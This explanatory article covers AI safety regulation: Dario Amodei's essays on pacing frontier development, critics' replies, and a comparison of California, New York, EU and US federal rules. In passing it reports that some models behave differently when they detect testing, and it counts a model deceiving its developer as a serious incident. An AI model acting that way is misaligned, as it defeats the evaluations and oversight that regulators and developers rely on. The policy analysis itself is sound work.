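Amodei also compares AI to cars and drugs. Drugs are the better comparison because regulators approve them when trials show that they work and are acceptably safe, whether or not anyone can explain how they work. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can calculate the load at which a wing will break and then confirm it with a test on the ground. An AI regulator would have to rely on trials, as drug regulators do. Unlike drugs, however, some models behave differently when they detect that they are being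 tested. A company can also reverse a release only if the model runs on its own computers. It cannot recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. He wanted them to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked why the AI industry should police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow, so it would gain from a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions.

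In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei addresses part of that criticism by describing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and a slower pace overall. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) gives some of the details. A company would assess the risks whenever it began developing a model or started using one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed organisation would carry out the audits and stage cyberattacks to see whether thieves could steal a model's weights. The government would block new models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

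These rules would apply earlier than a pre-release test and would cover models that a company never sells. None of the five requires an explanation of how a model works internally, although Amodei writes that losing control depends partly on how well people can look inside a model. An auditor could still ask for evidence about a model's internal workings. Whoever writes the standard would have to define "matching improvements", which is difficult because nobody yet has a scale for comparing a gain in capability with a gain in safety.

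Anthropic has begun to act on some of this without a law. It is delaying the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks and plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause the 2023 letter asked for, but it is still a pause by a company that had argued against stopping.

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as a belief that competent operation plus moderate caution will be enough, and he doubts it. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but does not think they will for superintelligence. He argues that Anthropic's effort to lead by example also pushes its rivals to build faster.

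Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he thinks complying with it should not protect a company from being sued when its carelessness causes harm. Mowshowitz supports both points and adds that lawsuits alone would not give companies enough reason to be careful. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

### What the law requires in December 2026

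Existing laws require less than Amodei calls for. The United States has no federal statute on the safety of leading models, so the main rules come from two states, the European Union and a voluntary federal scheme.

| Rules | Models they cover | What developers must do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | None, but fines of up to $1 million per violation |
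| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | None, but fines |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 | All such models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Document how they trained the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
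| US federal framework of June 2026 | The most advanced models | Give officials access up to 30 days before release, if they choose to take part | None in the framework itself |

Under SB 53, the largest developers write their own safety plans. A company can set a low standard, but it has to publish that standard and keep to it, so journalists, investors and courts can hold the company to it. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The definition of a serious incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the second description, if at all.

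New York nearly adopted a stricter law. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, using whatever evidence existed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that it be amended to remove the ban and bring the text close to California's. Amodei lists both acts, along with SB 315 in Illinois, among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported.

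The thresholds have quickly become outdated. Legislators chose 10^26 operations because computation was a fair guide to capability and developers can estimate it before training starts. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that number, including some that were among the most capable in the world. They seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though the EU's stricter duties begin at a tenth of that level and could still apply. Legislators are using computation as a stand-in for danger, but nobody fully understands how the two are related, and the relationship has already changed. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

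The EU goes furthest of the four in making companies test their models. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Signatories must assess the risk that people lose control of a model, along with the risks of cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but each company decides what is acceptable. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

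The American federal scheme is formally voluntary, and the June 2026 executive order that created it disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

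Officials decided whether the public could use a model more plainly here than in any of the other episodes. It is unclear what they needed to know before deciding, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Californian law has the opposite weakness, since everyone can read what a company must disclose but no official can use it to stop a release. Secret criteria make it harder to improve rules as knowledge improves, because researchers can't point out that a test is easy to fool if they don't know what the test is.

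None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to understand how a model works internally. They cover how much computation went into training, how the model behaves in tests, what safeguards surround it and what has gone wrong. The EU's code comes closest, but only because its list of possible safeguards includes methods that make visible reasoning more transparent. A law that required a full explanation of how a model works would amount to a halt, because it would ban every leading model. In April 2025, Amodei made a far milder suggestion, that companies disclose how they used interpretability before a release, which would fit easily into any of these laws. The disclosure would need to include how often the tools miss faults that researchers have planted on purpose.
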